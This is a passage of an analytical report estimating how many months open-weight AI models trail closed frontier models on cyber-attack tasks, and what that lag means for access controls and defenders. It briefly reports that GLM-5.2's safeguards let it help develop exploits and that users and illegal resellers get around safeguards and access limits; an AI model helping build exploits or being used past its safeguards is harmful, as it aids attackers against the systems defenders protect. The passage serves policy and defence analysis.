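| Lag | Doubling time of 4.7 months (AISI) | Doubling time of 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | Doubling time of 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) |
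|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5.7 months | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 months | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

Lyptus's estimate of the open-weight lag depends on one model, GLM-5, so it is not very precise. If GLM-5's time horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the lag would change by one doubling time, to zero or to more than 11 months. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that, since comparisons between models are more precise than single time horizons.

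A later estimate by AISI is similar. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It compared two recent models with older closed ones:

| Open-weight model | On separate hacking tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
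| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Open-weight models have a longer lag on AISI's cyber range than on its separate tasks. On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Lyptus's tasks resemble the separate tasks, so its figure for the lag may understate how far open-weight models trail in carrying out whole attacks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

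A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that the gap in ability has narrowed. With a lag of 8 months and the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the frontier's time horizon would be 2.0 times that of open-weight models. With a lag of 5.5 months and AISI's later doubling time of 4.7 months, it would be 2.3 times. The comparison is rough because the earlier doubling time was probably too long, but the gap in time horizon may not have narrowed even though the lag shortened.

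Doubling the time horizon also has only a modest effect on the success rate. On a curve with a steepness of 0.6, if an open-weight model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a closed model with twice the time horizon has a 65% chance. Price can matter more. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts don't help on tasks that the model always fails, but they are very useful for attacking many targets with familiar weaknesses.

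### How much time access limits buy

A developer can restrict a closed model to approved users, monitor how they use it and withdraw it. These controls don't work once anyone can download the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

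Adding 4 to 7 months to a closed model's release date gives a rough idea of when that time runs out. That would be between August and November 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and between March and June 2027 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026.

These dates assume that open-weight models keep the same lag behind closed ones. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, was still well behind the leading US models in exploiting flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's figures in that article show that Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but stayed behind US ones. If a closed model makes an unusually large jump, open-weight models could take longer to match it than the average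 lag suggests.

Access limits can also fail before an open-weight model catches up. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers, so some attackers already get around the limits. On the other hand, attackers may need time to put a newly released model to use. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, although this timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.2 contributed.

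The debate over access to Mythos still matters if defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up, though Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from the progress of those models that it does not. With a steady lag of 5.7 months, defenders would always have a model with about twice the time horizon of the one available to attackers. But this lead helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and can act on the results. If the lag is four months and an organisation takes six to install a fix, attackers have two months to exploit the flaw with an equally capable open-weight model.
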